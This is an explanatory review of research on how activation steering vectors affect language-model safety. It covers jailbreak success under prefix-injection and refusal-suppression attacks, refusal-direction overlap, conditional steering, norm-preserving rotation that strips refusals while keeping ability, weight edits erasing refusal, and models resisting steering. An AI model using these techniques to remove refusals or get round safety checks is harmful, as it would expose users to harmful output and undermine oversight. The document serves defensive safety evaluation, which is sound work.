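If steering vectors disturb safety because they overlap with it, a developer could check for that overlap before steering. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested whether this check works for jailbreaks. They used contrastive activation addition to make nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none of them explicitly about refusal. They added these to six models at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, then sent each model 100 harmful requests.

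They sent the requests on their own and with two jailbreaks: prefix injection, which tells the model to begin with a given agreeable sentence, and refusal suppression, which forbids apologies and words such as "cannot". Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points without a jailbreak, but with one the changes ranged from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57. In Qwen2.5 14B, the average change was 3 points for plain requests, 21 with prefix injection and 16 with refusal suppression.

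The effects of steering towards a trait were hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect. But steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made them harder to jailbreak. So did steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, which also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

Each vector's similarity to the refusal direction was far more informative. Li and colleagues extracted the refusal direction with Arditi and colleagues' method, then computed each vector's cosine similarity to it. Vectors that pointed partly along the refusal direction made jailbreaks less successful, and vectors that pointed against it made them more successful. The table shows how much of the variation between the nine vectors a linear fit on this similarity explains.

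| Model | No jailbreak | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 87% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 91% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84% | 88% | 91% |

With prefix injection, similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in five models but almost none in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. Steering changed the attack's success rate on that model by only 1.4 points on average, so there was hardly any variation to explain.

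Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap with the refusal direction. Under both jailbreaks, the fitted line relating similarity to attack success became steeper from the smallest Qwen model to the largest. In the 32-billion-parameter model under prefix injection, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an attack success rate about 19 percentage points lower per unit of steering strength. But there was no clear trend with model size without a jailbreak, so the conclusion may apply only to jailbreak attacks.

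A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction helped predict how it would change attack success, but removing the refusal component from the vectors shrank those changes by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the missing component.

### Why another study found no such link

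Ong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about cosine similarity. Across all pairs of steerable behaviours, the similarity between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in their effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal vector also did not predict the effect on refusal. If Li and colleagues' result carried over, the correlation between the two would have been strongly positive, but it was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. The upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals ranged from 0.06 to 0.19, depending on the model.

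The 23% figure doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who made no claim about pairs such as humour and coding style. Ong and colleagues point out that similarity can't predict every side effect, because it is the same in both directions, while steering one behaviour sometimes increases a second even though steering the second decreases the first. In each such pair, a symmetric measure gets one of the two signs wrong. If these reversals make up 18% to 26% of mutually linked pairs, they cause unavoidable errors in only 9% to 13% of the effects, so most of the failure must have other causes.

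The results for refusal do conflict, and the two studies differ in several ways that might explain it.

Li and colleagues tested each line on the same nine vectors they had used to fit it, whereas the 23% figure comes from predicting behaviours left out of the fit. Testing on left-out data usually gives a lower score, but with nine points and a single predictor, a fit of 85% would typically fall only to about 75%. Ong and colleagues' refusal correlations didn't use left-out data either, so this difference can't resolve the conflict.

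The number of vectors matters more, because Li and colleagues used only nine. These fell into two groups, one aligned with refusal and one opposed to it, and a line through two clusters can fit well without showing what happens to vectors in between. The results from the six models aren't independent either, because each model's vectors came from the same nine sets of examples. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, since most of the correlations had less than a one in 1,000 chance of arising if there were no relationship. More plausibly, the relationship holds for some kinds of vector but not across the wider range of 46 to 51 that Ong and colleagues tested.

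Similarity also predicted the results well when Li and colleagues used plain harmful requests, so jailbreaks alone can't explain the disagreement. But Ong and colleagues could have missed a real relationship because they used few requests that a model might refuse. Five of their six prompt sets gave a model little reason to refuse, and the sixth mixed borderline questions with harmless ones. If a vector lowered the refusal score by 0.6 points on the sixth set and had no effect on the other five, the average drop would be 0.1 points, about the smallest effect their experiment could reliably detect.

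The two groups also appear to have meant different things by refusal. Li and colleagues found their direction by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. Ong and colleagues seem to have used the strict refusal vector from their own list, which they built from prompts that brought out or suppressed that behaviour. Their judge also gave higher refusal scores to answers with heavy warnings. A vector that makes a model's answers more elaborate could add such warnings without preventing any harm.

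To distinguish between these explanations, someone would need to test Ong and colleagues' larger set of vectors on harmful requests and compare those vectors with Li and colleagues' refusal direction. Neither group did this. Until someone does, a vector that points strongly against refusal is a reason for concern, but a low similarity doesn't show that a vector is safe.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* tested another simple measurement, the distance between the two sets of example activations, to see whether steering works better when they lie further apart. Across 50 behaviours, this distance did not predict how strongly the steered answers showed the intended trait.

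### Forecasting side effects before steering

Comparing two vectors ignores what the model does with a vector after someone adds it. Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that follows the vector through the next few layers. It has two parts, both learned from ordinary, unsteered answers:

- The propagation map, W, is a table of numbers that predicts the activation at a later layer from the activation at the layer where steering takes place. In Gemma 3 4B, it runs from layer 16 to layer 20.
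- Each behaviour has a probe, a direction at the later layer that predicts the judge's score for that behaviour.

The forecast combines them:

predicted side effect = (W × steering vector) · probe for the other behaviour

Suppose the map turns the steering vector (1, 0) into (2, −1). If the probe for empathy is (0.5, 0.5), the prediction is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so empathy should increase. If the probe for brevity is (0, 1), the prediction is −1, so answers should become less brief. Only the sign and ranking of the predictions matter, because they don't estimate how many points a score will change. Swapping the steered and measured behaviours changes both the vector and the probe, so the predictions for the two directions can have opposite signs.

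The method needed 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, compared with about 128,000 steered answers for the full measurement. For a new vector, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured side effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Both are far below the maximum of 0.83 to 0.91 that Ong and colleagues estimate is possible given measurement noise. These figures cover the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. On the full list, the correlation for the method's predictions fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

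In Ong and colleagues' test, the forecast correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease for 68% to 78% of the effects it ranked in the largest tenth. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Cosine similarity did almost as well as the forecast by the same standard, at 66% to 75%, and chance could explain the difference in each model. Unlike cosine similarity, the forecast also covers behaviours without a working steering vector, which is its clearer advantage.

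The forecast's main weakness is that it misses many of the largest side effects. The tenth of possible effects that it flagged included only 18% to 23% of the largest real ones, although it predicted the correct direction for at least 90% of the large effects it flagged. To find 62% to 69% of the largest effects, a developer would have to check half of all possible effects.

A simpler method was better than the forecast at finding the largest effects. Some behaviours are easily disturbed whatever the developer steers, so Ong and colleagues ranked behaviours by how much other vectors had changed them on average. Of the ranking's top five behaviours for a new vector, 42% to 54% were among the most strongly affected, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. Making the ranking requires existing measurements of many vectors in the same model. With those measurements, a developer could use the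 ranking to decide which behaviours to test first and the forecast to anticipate the direction of change. The developer would still need to test with jailbreaks, because Ong and colleagues' prompts didn't include any.

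## How can the side effects be reduced?

Developers can use a forecast to anticipate a side effect, but they need other methods to remove it. Researchers have tried steering fewer inputs, editing the steering vector, changing how the software applies the vector, and training the model to tolerate it.

### Steering only flagged inputs

Conditional steering avoids side effects on harmless requests by leaving them unsteered. The software first tests the input and adds the steering vector only if the test flags it. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses two vectors to do this. A refusal vector changes the model's behaviour in the usual way, while a condition vector represents a type of request, such as harmful requests or questions about law.

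To compute the condition vector for harmful requests, they recorded activations for 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, then found the direction along which these activations varied most. In its basic form, the test measures how closely a new activation h lines up with the condition vector c:

similarity = |h·c| ÷ (length of h × length of c)

If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the similarity is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would add the refusal vector from then on. An automatic search chooses the layer, the threshold and whether steering starts above or below it.

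The table shows the share of requests that three models refused before and after Lee and colleagues added conditional steering.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

An unconditional refusal vector made the same models refuse harmless requests too. But the harmless requests in this test, such as naming two countries that use the euro, were everyday instructions that are easy to tell apart from harmful ones. The results provide little evidence about harmless questions that sound dangerous, or about harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

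Developers can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. Reversing a condition makes a model refuse everything except one topic. This worked better when the permitted topic was very different from the others.

Activation capping and the image methods that respond to each prompt or picture also steer only some inputs. At each token, *GAPS* (2026) changes a number in the activation only if that number helps distinguish the wanted concept from the unwanted one and its current value looks more like the unwanted one.

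### When the test is wrong

Conditional steering depends on the test that decides when to steer. It adds no protection when the test misses a harmful request, and it has all its side effects when the test flags a harmless one.

In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) measured false alarms and missed attacks for two ways of deciding when to steer Llama 2 7B. One was a probe on the model's own activations, and the other was a separate model, Llama Guard 2. The probe flagged 20% of the ordinary requests in MT-Bench, which would have been steered unnecessarily, and 67% of a set of attacks. Llama Guard 2 flagged none of the ordinary requests and 70% of the attacks. Some requests in the attack set were not clearly harmful, so not every unflagged request was a mistake.

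The next table shows what this did to a version of the model that they had already trained to tolerate steering.

| Inputs steered | Attack success | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 6.63 |
| All | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| Flagged by the probe | 19.6% | 6.59 |
| Flagged by Llama Guard 2 | 19.2% | 6.63 |

Both classifiers restored most or all of the lost conversation quality. But with the probe, steering reduced attack success by only 0.8 points instead of 2.7, even though the probe flagged two thirds of the attacks. The probe may have missed many of the prompts where steering would have helped, although chance could explain differences this small.

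Errors can do more harm when the software also chooses which way to steer. In *SCANS*, Cao, Yang and Zhao add a refusal vector to the model's activations when a request seems harmful and subtract it when the request seems harmless. To classify a request, the software appends an agreeable word such as "Sure" and measures how the activations change. It steers towards refusal if the change is similar enough to the average change for known harmful requests.

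On Llama 2 7B, this reduced refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 58% to 9.2%, while refusals of unsafe ones fell from 100% to 93.5%. The balance between answering safe prompts and refusing unsafe ones depended heavily on the similarity threshold.

| Threshold | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 33.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 93.5% |
| 0.80 | 3.6% | 71.0% |

When conditional steering misses a harmful request, the model still has its ordinary safety training, but when SCANS misses one, it steers the model away from refusal and makes it less safe than it was without steering. SCANS also steers every input either toward or away from refusal, so it affects unrelated tasks. It lowered MMLU accuracy from 47.2% to 40.5% in Llama 2 7B, but only from 53.6% to 53.0% in the 13B version.

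Limiting the intervention to a few tokens doesn't replace a good test of the input. SafeDecoding, a contrastive-decoding method, changes token probabilities rather than activations, and only at the start of an answer. When Cao and colleagues ran it on the safe XSTest prompts, refusals still rose from 58% to 75.6% in Llama 2 7B and from 20.8% to 55.2% in Vicuna 7B.

### Removing the refusal component

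If a vector weakens safety because part of it points against refusal, a developer can subtract that part before using the vector. With a refusal direction r of length 1, the formula is:

cleaned v = v − (v·r) × r

Suppose the steering vector v is (3, 4) and the refusal direction r is (1, 0). Then v·r is 3, and the cleaned vector is (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). Adding the cleaned vector does not change an activation's projection on the refusal direction at that layer. The second component is still 4, but the vector's length has fallen from 5 to 4, and the removed component may have contributed to the intended behaviour. For example, a vector for caution about medical advice might work partly by making the model refuse to diagnose people.

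In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li and colleagues applied this formula to their nine trait vectors. Under the prefix-injection jailbreak, steering had changed the attack success rate of Qwen2.5 14B by an average of 20.6 percentage points, and the subtraction reduced this to 17.4 points. For Llama 2 7B, the average change fell from 2.8 to 2.1 points. These averages count improvements in safety as well as losses, so the subtraction also weakened vectors that had made the models harder to jailbreak.

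More than four fifths of the effect on the Qwen model therefore remained, which fits the idea that refusal involves more than one direction. The approach is even less promising for side effects in general, because Ong and colleagues found that similarity between vectors is a poor predictor of side effects.

### Separating false refusals from real ones

Partial orthogonalisation applies the same subtraction to a different problem, which is how to reduce over-refusal without weakening real refusals. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) starts with one direction for false refusals, w, and another for true refusals, v, which has length 1:

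adjusted w = w − λ × (w·v) × v

The software then erases the adjusted direction from the model's activations. At λ = 1, the adjusted direction is perpendicular to the true-refusal direction, so erasing it doesn't change an activation's projection on true refusal at that point in the model. At λ = 0.5, the vector (3, 4) from the earlier example would become (1.5, 4), which still overlaps with the true-refusal direction, (1, 0). A lower λ makes the model less cautious about ambiguous requests, such as how to cut off a fish's head, but it also protects true refusals less.

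Goyal and Daumé compared partial orthogonalisation with ordinary difference-in-means steering. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain in compliance with harmless questions that sound dangerous and the loss of safety when harmful requests came with jailbreak text.

| Model | Compliance gain, difference in means | Compliance gain, partial orthogonalisation | Safety loss, difference in means | Safety loss, partial orthogonalisation |
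|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 9 | 28 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 7 | 16 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32 | 28 | 15 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 9 | 16 | 10 |

Partial orthogonalisation reduced the loss in every model but never came close to removing it. In Gemma, it also halved the gain in compliance, as weaker steering would. On OR-Bench, however, it raised compliance at least as much as difference in means did in three of the four models, including Gemma, so weaker steering probably isn't the whole explanation. The protected direction comes from plain harmful requests, and jailbreak text can move a request away from it.

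*ALTSTEER* (2026) uses projection to improve refusals. It computes a vector from the difference between refusals with an explanation and bare refusals, then removes the refusal component. The remaining vector is meant to make the model offer something constructive after it declines.

### Choosing different examples

Another option is to compute a separate vector for each kind of harm. *SAFESTEER* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) does this for categories such as physical harm and adult content, to get safe answers on the same topic instead of refusals. For hate, harassment and violence, steering cut Llama 3 8B's share of unsafe answers from 92.5% to zero, but also lowered the coherence score from 2.97 to 1.87. Some of the steered answers may have been safe only because they made little sense.

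That vector contrasted harmful questions with harmless versions from the same category. When Ghosh and colleagues used unrelated everyday instructions as the harmless examples, unsafe answers again fell to zero, while coherence fell only from 2.95 to 2.73. They reported the two results at different layers, so the examples may not account for the whole improvement, but closely matched examples aren't always the better choice.

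### Rotating activations at selected layers

Adding a vector changes an activation's length as well as its direction. For example, adding (5, 0) to (3, 4) gives (8, 4), which increases the length from 5 to 8.9. Rotating (3, 4) to (4, 3) also moves it towards the first axis but keeps its length at 5. Steering by rotation is called norm-preserving because a vector's norm is its length.

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) combined rotation with a rule for choosing layers. They steer only at layers where the average harmful request and the average harmless request have projections of opposite sign on the chosen direction. They argue that steering at other layers disturbs the model without a clear distinction to act on.

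The researchers measured success by how often steering made a model comply with harmful requests. With ordinary addition, Qwen2.5 3B gave harmful answers to 51% of these requests, and its score on 100 school mathematics problems fell from 88% to zero. With selective rotation, it gave harmful answers to 85%, and its mathematics score stayed at 88%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 85% in mathematics without steering, 64% with addition and 88% with rotation. The researchers tested addition at only one strength, so weaker addition might have done less damage.

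These results suggest that much of the damage to ability is avoidable. They don't show that rotation protects other safety behaviours, because the experiment was meant to remove refusals and didn't test steering as a defence. The method would also help an attacker with access to the weights, since it leaves the jailbroken model competent.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) also preserves length, but because changes in some directions in activation space disrupt the model more than changes in others, its method searches for the least disruptive change that achieves a fixed amount of steering.

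### Replacing part of the network

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, replace the MLP at one layer with a transcoder and apply the steering there. A transcoder is a network trained to produce the same output as the MLP from the same input. It has many features, 65,536 in the Gemma models, but only some are active at once. A sparse autoencoder has similar features but reconstructs an activation instead of computing the MLP's output. Because the transcoder's features are sparse, steering can act on a few of them, here 256, with less risk of disturbing others.

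Yu and colleagues train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector. The training has three goals:

1. With steering on, the target behaviour should become stronger.
2. With steering on, answers to harmful requests should stay close to the original model's.
3. With steering off, all answers should stay close to the original model's.

They then discard the temporary vector, freeze the transcoder and compute an ordinary steering vector from its features.

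The target behaviour in the experiments was corrigibility, which has no obvious connection with answering harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate on 1,073 harmful requests from three datasets not used in training. It includes OPIUM, a method that trains the steering vector, not the network, to protect safety.

| Model | No steering | Contrastive activation addition | OPIUM | Activation addition with transcoder |
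|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.4% | 45.9% | 38.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2% | 25.8% | 17.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.9% | 32.8% | 26.3% | 12.3% |

OPIUM almost eliminated the side effect in Llama but left most of it in the Gemma models. The transcoder brought all three models close to or below their unsteered rates and kept most of the intended effect. In Gemma 3 4B, the probability of the corrigible answer was 77.1% without steering, 80.3% with ordinary steering and 79.5% with the transcoder.

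Yu and colleagues found that installing the transcoder in Gemma 3 12B, without steering, raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 73.2% to 78.2%. Adding steering raised it to 84.1%. Nearly half of the total gain therefore came from the transcoder itself, and would remain even if a developer set α to zero.

The test used harmful requests without jailbreak text, and Goyal and Daumé's results show how misleading such a test can be. The developer also has to choose the target and the behaviour to protect before training, so training provides no direct protection against side effects that nobody anticipated.

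### Training the model to tolerate steering

Stickland and colleagues prepared the whole model for steering with a method they call KL-then-steer. They added randomly chosen steering vectors at random strengths while the model processed ordinary requests, and adjusted its weights to keep its next-token probabilities close to those of the original, unsteered model, as measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This training could have taught the model to ignore steering altogether, but steering still affected its responses to jailbreak prompts, probably because those prompts look so different from the ordinary requests in the training data.

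The table compares results for Llama 2 7B, with a steering strength of 0.5 where steering was on. The last row shows a simpler alternative, fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, half of them about safety.

| Model | Attack success | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, unsteered | 20.3% | 6.53 |
| Original, steered | 19.3% | 6.05 |
| Prepared, steered | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| Fine-tuned, unsteered | 14.3% | 6.43 |

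Preparing the model for steering removed more than half of the loss in conversation quality. But it took 200,000 examples and about 12 hours on one graphics processor, which gives up steering's main advantage, that it needs no training. Fine-tuning used 768 examples, took 50 minutes and stopped more attacks at the same level of quality. Stickland and colleagues report that their best method, which combines preparation, steering and fine-tuning, prevents 44% of jailbreaks. In their detailed results for the standard version of this combination, attack success fell from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of about a third.

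Preparation may still be worthwhile for a developer who expects to need many different vectors, because the same prepared model also responded well to steering against sycophancy. The share of questions on which it chose the user's suggested answer fell from 68% to 35%, and its accuracy on the same questions rose from 28% to 41%. Its MT-Bench score hardly changed.

### What to measure before deployment

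None of these remedies removes the need to test the steered model. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch. The developer should test the model with and without it, include automated attacks, and repeat the tests whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes. Goyal and Daumé's three kinds of specificity provide a basis for a list of checks:

1. **The intended effect.** Measure it on new requests, with a separate score for coherence, and compare it with what a well-written prompt achieves.
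2. **General ability.** Include long answers, conversations of many turns, and the languages and dialects that users actually write in.
3. **Neighbouring behaviour.** Measure refusals of plainly harmful requests and of harmless ones that resemble them, and check other behaviours that a forecast or earlier measurements have marked as easily disturbed.
4. **Resistance to attack.** Repeat the harmful requests with known jailbreaks, then with an attacker who can adapt to the steered model and try many times.
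5. **Errors of the test, if steering is conditional.** Count missed attacks and false alarms separately, and include jailbreaks written to get past the test.

The number of requests limits what these checks can show. If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 independent requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.

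The research on these remedies does not establish whether any developer steers the model it offers to the public. Lee and colleagues include researchers from IBM, and Ghosh and colleagues include researchers from Nvidia, but both groups report experiments on open-weight models, not on a product. A developer's documentation would be better evidence, especially if it stated what the steering was for, when it was active and how the model performed without it.

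## Does steering fix unsafe behaviour or mask it?

Even steering without side effects could leave the source of an unsafe behaviour in place and merely keep it out of the answers. A behaviour hidden in this way could return in a situation that nobody tested. Four questions help to tell a mask from a fix:

1. Does the unsafe behaviour return when the developer switches steering off?
2. Does it return with new prompts or attacks?
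3. Does the model still represent and pursue the unsafe course internally, whatever it writes?
4. Does the model go back to the unsafe behaviour while steering continues?

A "yes" to any of these questions is evidence that steering masks unsafe behaviour. The same questions apply to safety training, so a "yes" counts against steering in particular only if training does better.

Whether steering keeps a model safe against new prompts and attacks depends on the vector. Steering designed as a defence stopped many known attacks and, in a few tests, most adaptive ones. Steering for other purposes often made models easier to jailbreak.

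### What happens when steering stops

Inference-time steering always fails the switch-off test, because removing the steering code restores the original model exactly. This may not matter if a company runs the model itself and steers every request, because users never use the unsteered model. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) presents local, reversible control as distinguishing steering from fine-tuning.

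But a plan to keep steering on at all times depends on the company's operations, which can fail. Someone could steal the weights, or an engineer could deploy a copy without the steering code. An update to the model could also mean that the old vector no longer quite matches the behaviour it once controlled. A developer who relies on steering therefore needs to know how dangerous the unsteered model is.

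Steering that is written into the weights can't simply be turned off at inference time, but later training can still undo its effect. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to erase or weaken the refusal direction. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary instruction data in which roughly 0.1% of the answers were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, although the fine-tuning had reversed less than 1% of the weight edit, so the restored refusals evidently relied on a different mechanism. After reinforcement learning on different data, the refusal rate stayed at 7%.

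The behaviour that returned in this experiment was safe. Glass and colleagues didn't test a vector that makes models safer, but fine-tuning on a customer's data could presumably weaken its effect too, while the edit still looked intact. They recommend retesting embedded steering after any further training.

### What changes inside the model

Steering for refusal seems to change a model's response more than its judgement of whether the request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tested this by following a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "No" or "Certainly". Steering with a harmfulness direction switched the answer to "Certainly", but steering with the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", even though that direction makes models refuse.

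The result clearly separates the two directions, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement. "No" is also a natural word for a refusal, so the refusal direction may make that answer more likely whatever the model's judgement.

If steering makes a model refuse a request that it still represents as harmless, the refusal has little to do with the model's judgement of harm. Steering against a jailbreak can be closer to a fix. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signals without weakening the model's judgement that the request is harmful. In those cases, steering restores the refusal that would normally follow from that judgement. Evidence that a steered model still represents harm therefore doesn't by itself show that steering is masking unsafe behaviour, since a model needs that information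 to refuse the right requests.

A stricter test is whether steering puts the model in the state it would reach if it produced the wanted behaviour unaided. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tried this with two word tasks: English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model and changing verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model. Their prompts contained worked examples with the answers shuffled, which hid the task. They then tried to restore the right answer in several ways:

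| Change to the shuffled prompt's activations | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Copy it in at the chosen layer only | 1% | −2% |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Add the steering vector, shrunk to the natural size | 1% | 2% |

The percentages show the gain in the right answer's score relative to the first row. "Natural size" means the typical distance between the activations for the shuffled and correct prompts. At full strength, the vector was 77 times that size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, so it can't simply have recreated the natural state at that layer. In further tests on four word tasks, subtracting the vector a little later removed its effect, so it hadn't caused a lasting change of state.

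Some edits do change the information a model uses in its computation. Shih and colleagues also trained a model to track a puzzle by writing down its current state after each move. They altered one hidden part of that state in the activations and left the written text unchanged. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. A similar test for refusal would be difficult to design because no known rule determines what the next step should be.

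These were word tasks and puzzles, and safety steering could work differently. When conversations were replayed with activation capping, Qwen kept talking with the user and redirected the conversation, which a vector that only inserted an apology could not do. However, this evidence is behavioural, and the experiments by Shih and colleagues show that the same answer can come from different internal states.

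### Models that recover while steering continues

A model can also return to its original course while the steering vector is still active. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) calls this endogenous steering resistance, meaning resistance that comes from within the model.

They gave five Llama and Gemma models 38 requests for explanations, on subjects such as mathematics and housekeeping. They added a sparse-autoencoder feature for an unrelated topic at every token of the answer. A judge model counted a new attempt whenever the answer contained an explicit restart, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt for how well it answered the question and avoided the added topic. They set each feature's strength so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

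In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked about calculating probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It began by explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, and its score rose from 0 to 75. The second attempt still mentioned Snell's law, an equation from optics, so the steering still had some influence.

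Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. It restarted and improved in 3.8% of the 4,877, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1% of theirs. These figures exclude answers in which the model returned to the question without an explicit restart. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering. Recovery was most common when steering was just below the calibrated strength, which pushed the answer off topic but left the model coherent enough to correct it.

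To find features involved in these restarts, McKenzie and colleagues then compared the model's activations on matching questions and answers with those on shuffled pairs. They found 26 features that differed. Setting these to zero during steering cut the share of answers with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share with a successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features of similar activity had no such effect. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts still happened when they were set to zero.

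Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, so "resistance" doesn't necessarily mean that the model detects the vector. When the researchers copied the off-topic openings into a fresh run without steering, the model restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time and improved in about 95% of those cases. Under steering, it restarted 2% to 3% of the time and improved in about 50% of those cases, so steering made the model both less likely to correct itself and worse at it.

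It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Across 447 recoveries, the researchers compared how well steered text answered the question in three situations. It scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism that the correction activates.

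These results show that a model can return to the user's question while it is still being steered away from it. They don't show whether a model steered into refusing would return to a harmful answer, and McKenzie and colleagues list safety-related steering as an open problem. It might, because the harmful request stays in the prompt after the model refuses, just as the probability question did. But a refusal is a normal reply to such a request, whereas an account of probability based on body positions is plainly wrong, so the model may have much less to correct. Safety training could even help a model recover from steering towards harm.

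McKenzie and colleagues tried a prompt that told Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, and its rate of successful recovery rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. This is worrying because an attacker could add a similar instruction to a harmful request, though the study didn't test that.

Training a model to detect steering doesn't make it resist steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a steering vector and which concept it represented. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for new concepts, with no false alarms. But when the researchers steered five of the fine-tuned models towards wrong answers to factual questions, these models gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the original models did. This was partly because strong steering often made the original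 models incoherent, while the fine-tuned models still gave the wrong answers fluently.

### Adding the vector during training

A developer can also use a steering vector only during training, so there is no steering to switch off once the model is in use. In this method, called preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait that the training data would otherwise teach, fine-tuning shifts the weights less towards that trait.

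In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested how preventative steering affects refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data displaying either sycophancy or hallucination while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench after they removed the vector.

| Model | Hallucination, strength 0 | Hallucination, strength 3 | Sycophancy, strength 0 | Sycophancy, strength 3 |
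|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

The hallucination vector made the models far harder to attack, but it had much less effect on hallucination, which still scored at least 70% in every model. Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened refusals, and that much of the apparent gain came from preventing this damage. Even at high steering strengths, the two Qwen models complied with roughly 25% to 43% of the unsafe XSTest prompts.

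The effect of sycophancy steering on safety depended on the test. In Qwen2.5 14B, the StrongREJECT harm score fell from 67% to 61%, but compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%. In Llama, HarmBench attacks succeeded more often, while XSTest compliance fell slightly. MMLU scores changed by no more than 2.1 points as steering strength increased, so they did not reflect these shifts.

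Tang and colleagues also tried the usual inference-time method, subtracting each vector while the model generated its answers. This pushed both traits below 6% in every model. Coherence stayed above 89% except when they subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama at strength 3, which lowered it to 40%.

The audit can't show which method is better, because the two started from different models. The researchers subtracted the vectors from the original models, which showed the traits only 4% to 34% of the time. They applied preventative steering during fine-tuning that raised those rates to 89% to 100% without the vector. The two methods never produced the same level of a trait, so their side effects can't be compared fairly. The researchers also measured attack success only for preventative steering. Subtracting the vectors from the fine-tuned models and running the same attacks would allow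 a direct comparison. Several runs would be preferable, since each figure in the audit comes from a single run.

Preventative steering passes the switch-off test because the vector is removed before testing begins. But a large amount of hallucination remained, so a change in the weights can still be an incomplete fix.

### Is safety training any deeper?

One argument that steering only masks unsafe behaviour is that compliance steering mainly affected the first few tokens of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why ordinary safety training also mainly changes the first few tokens. A base model can already continue whatever text it has begun, so once it has learned to open with a refusal, it needs little further training to finish one, and its predictions for later tokens change little.

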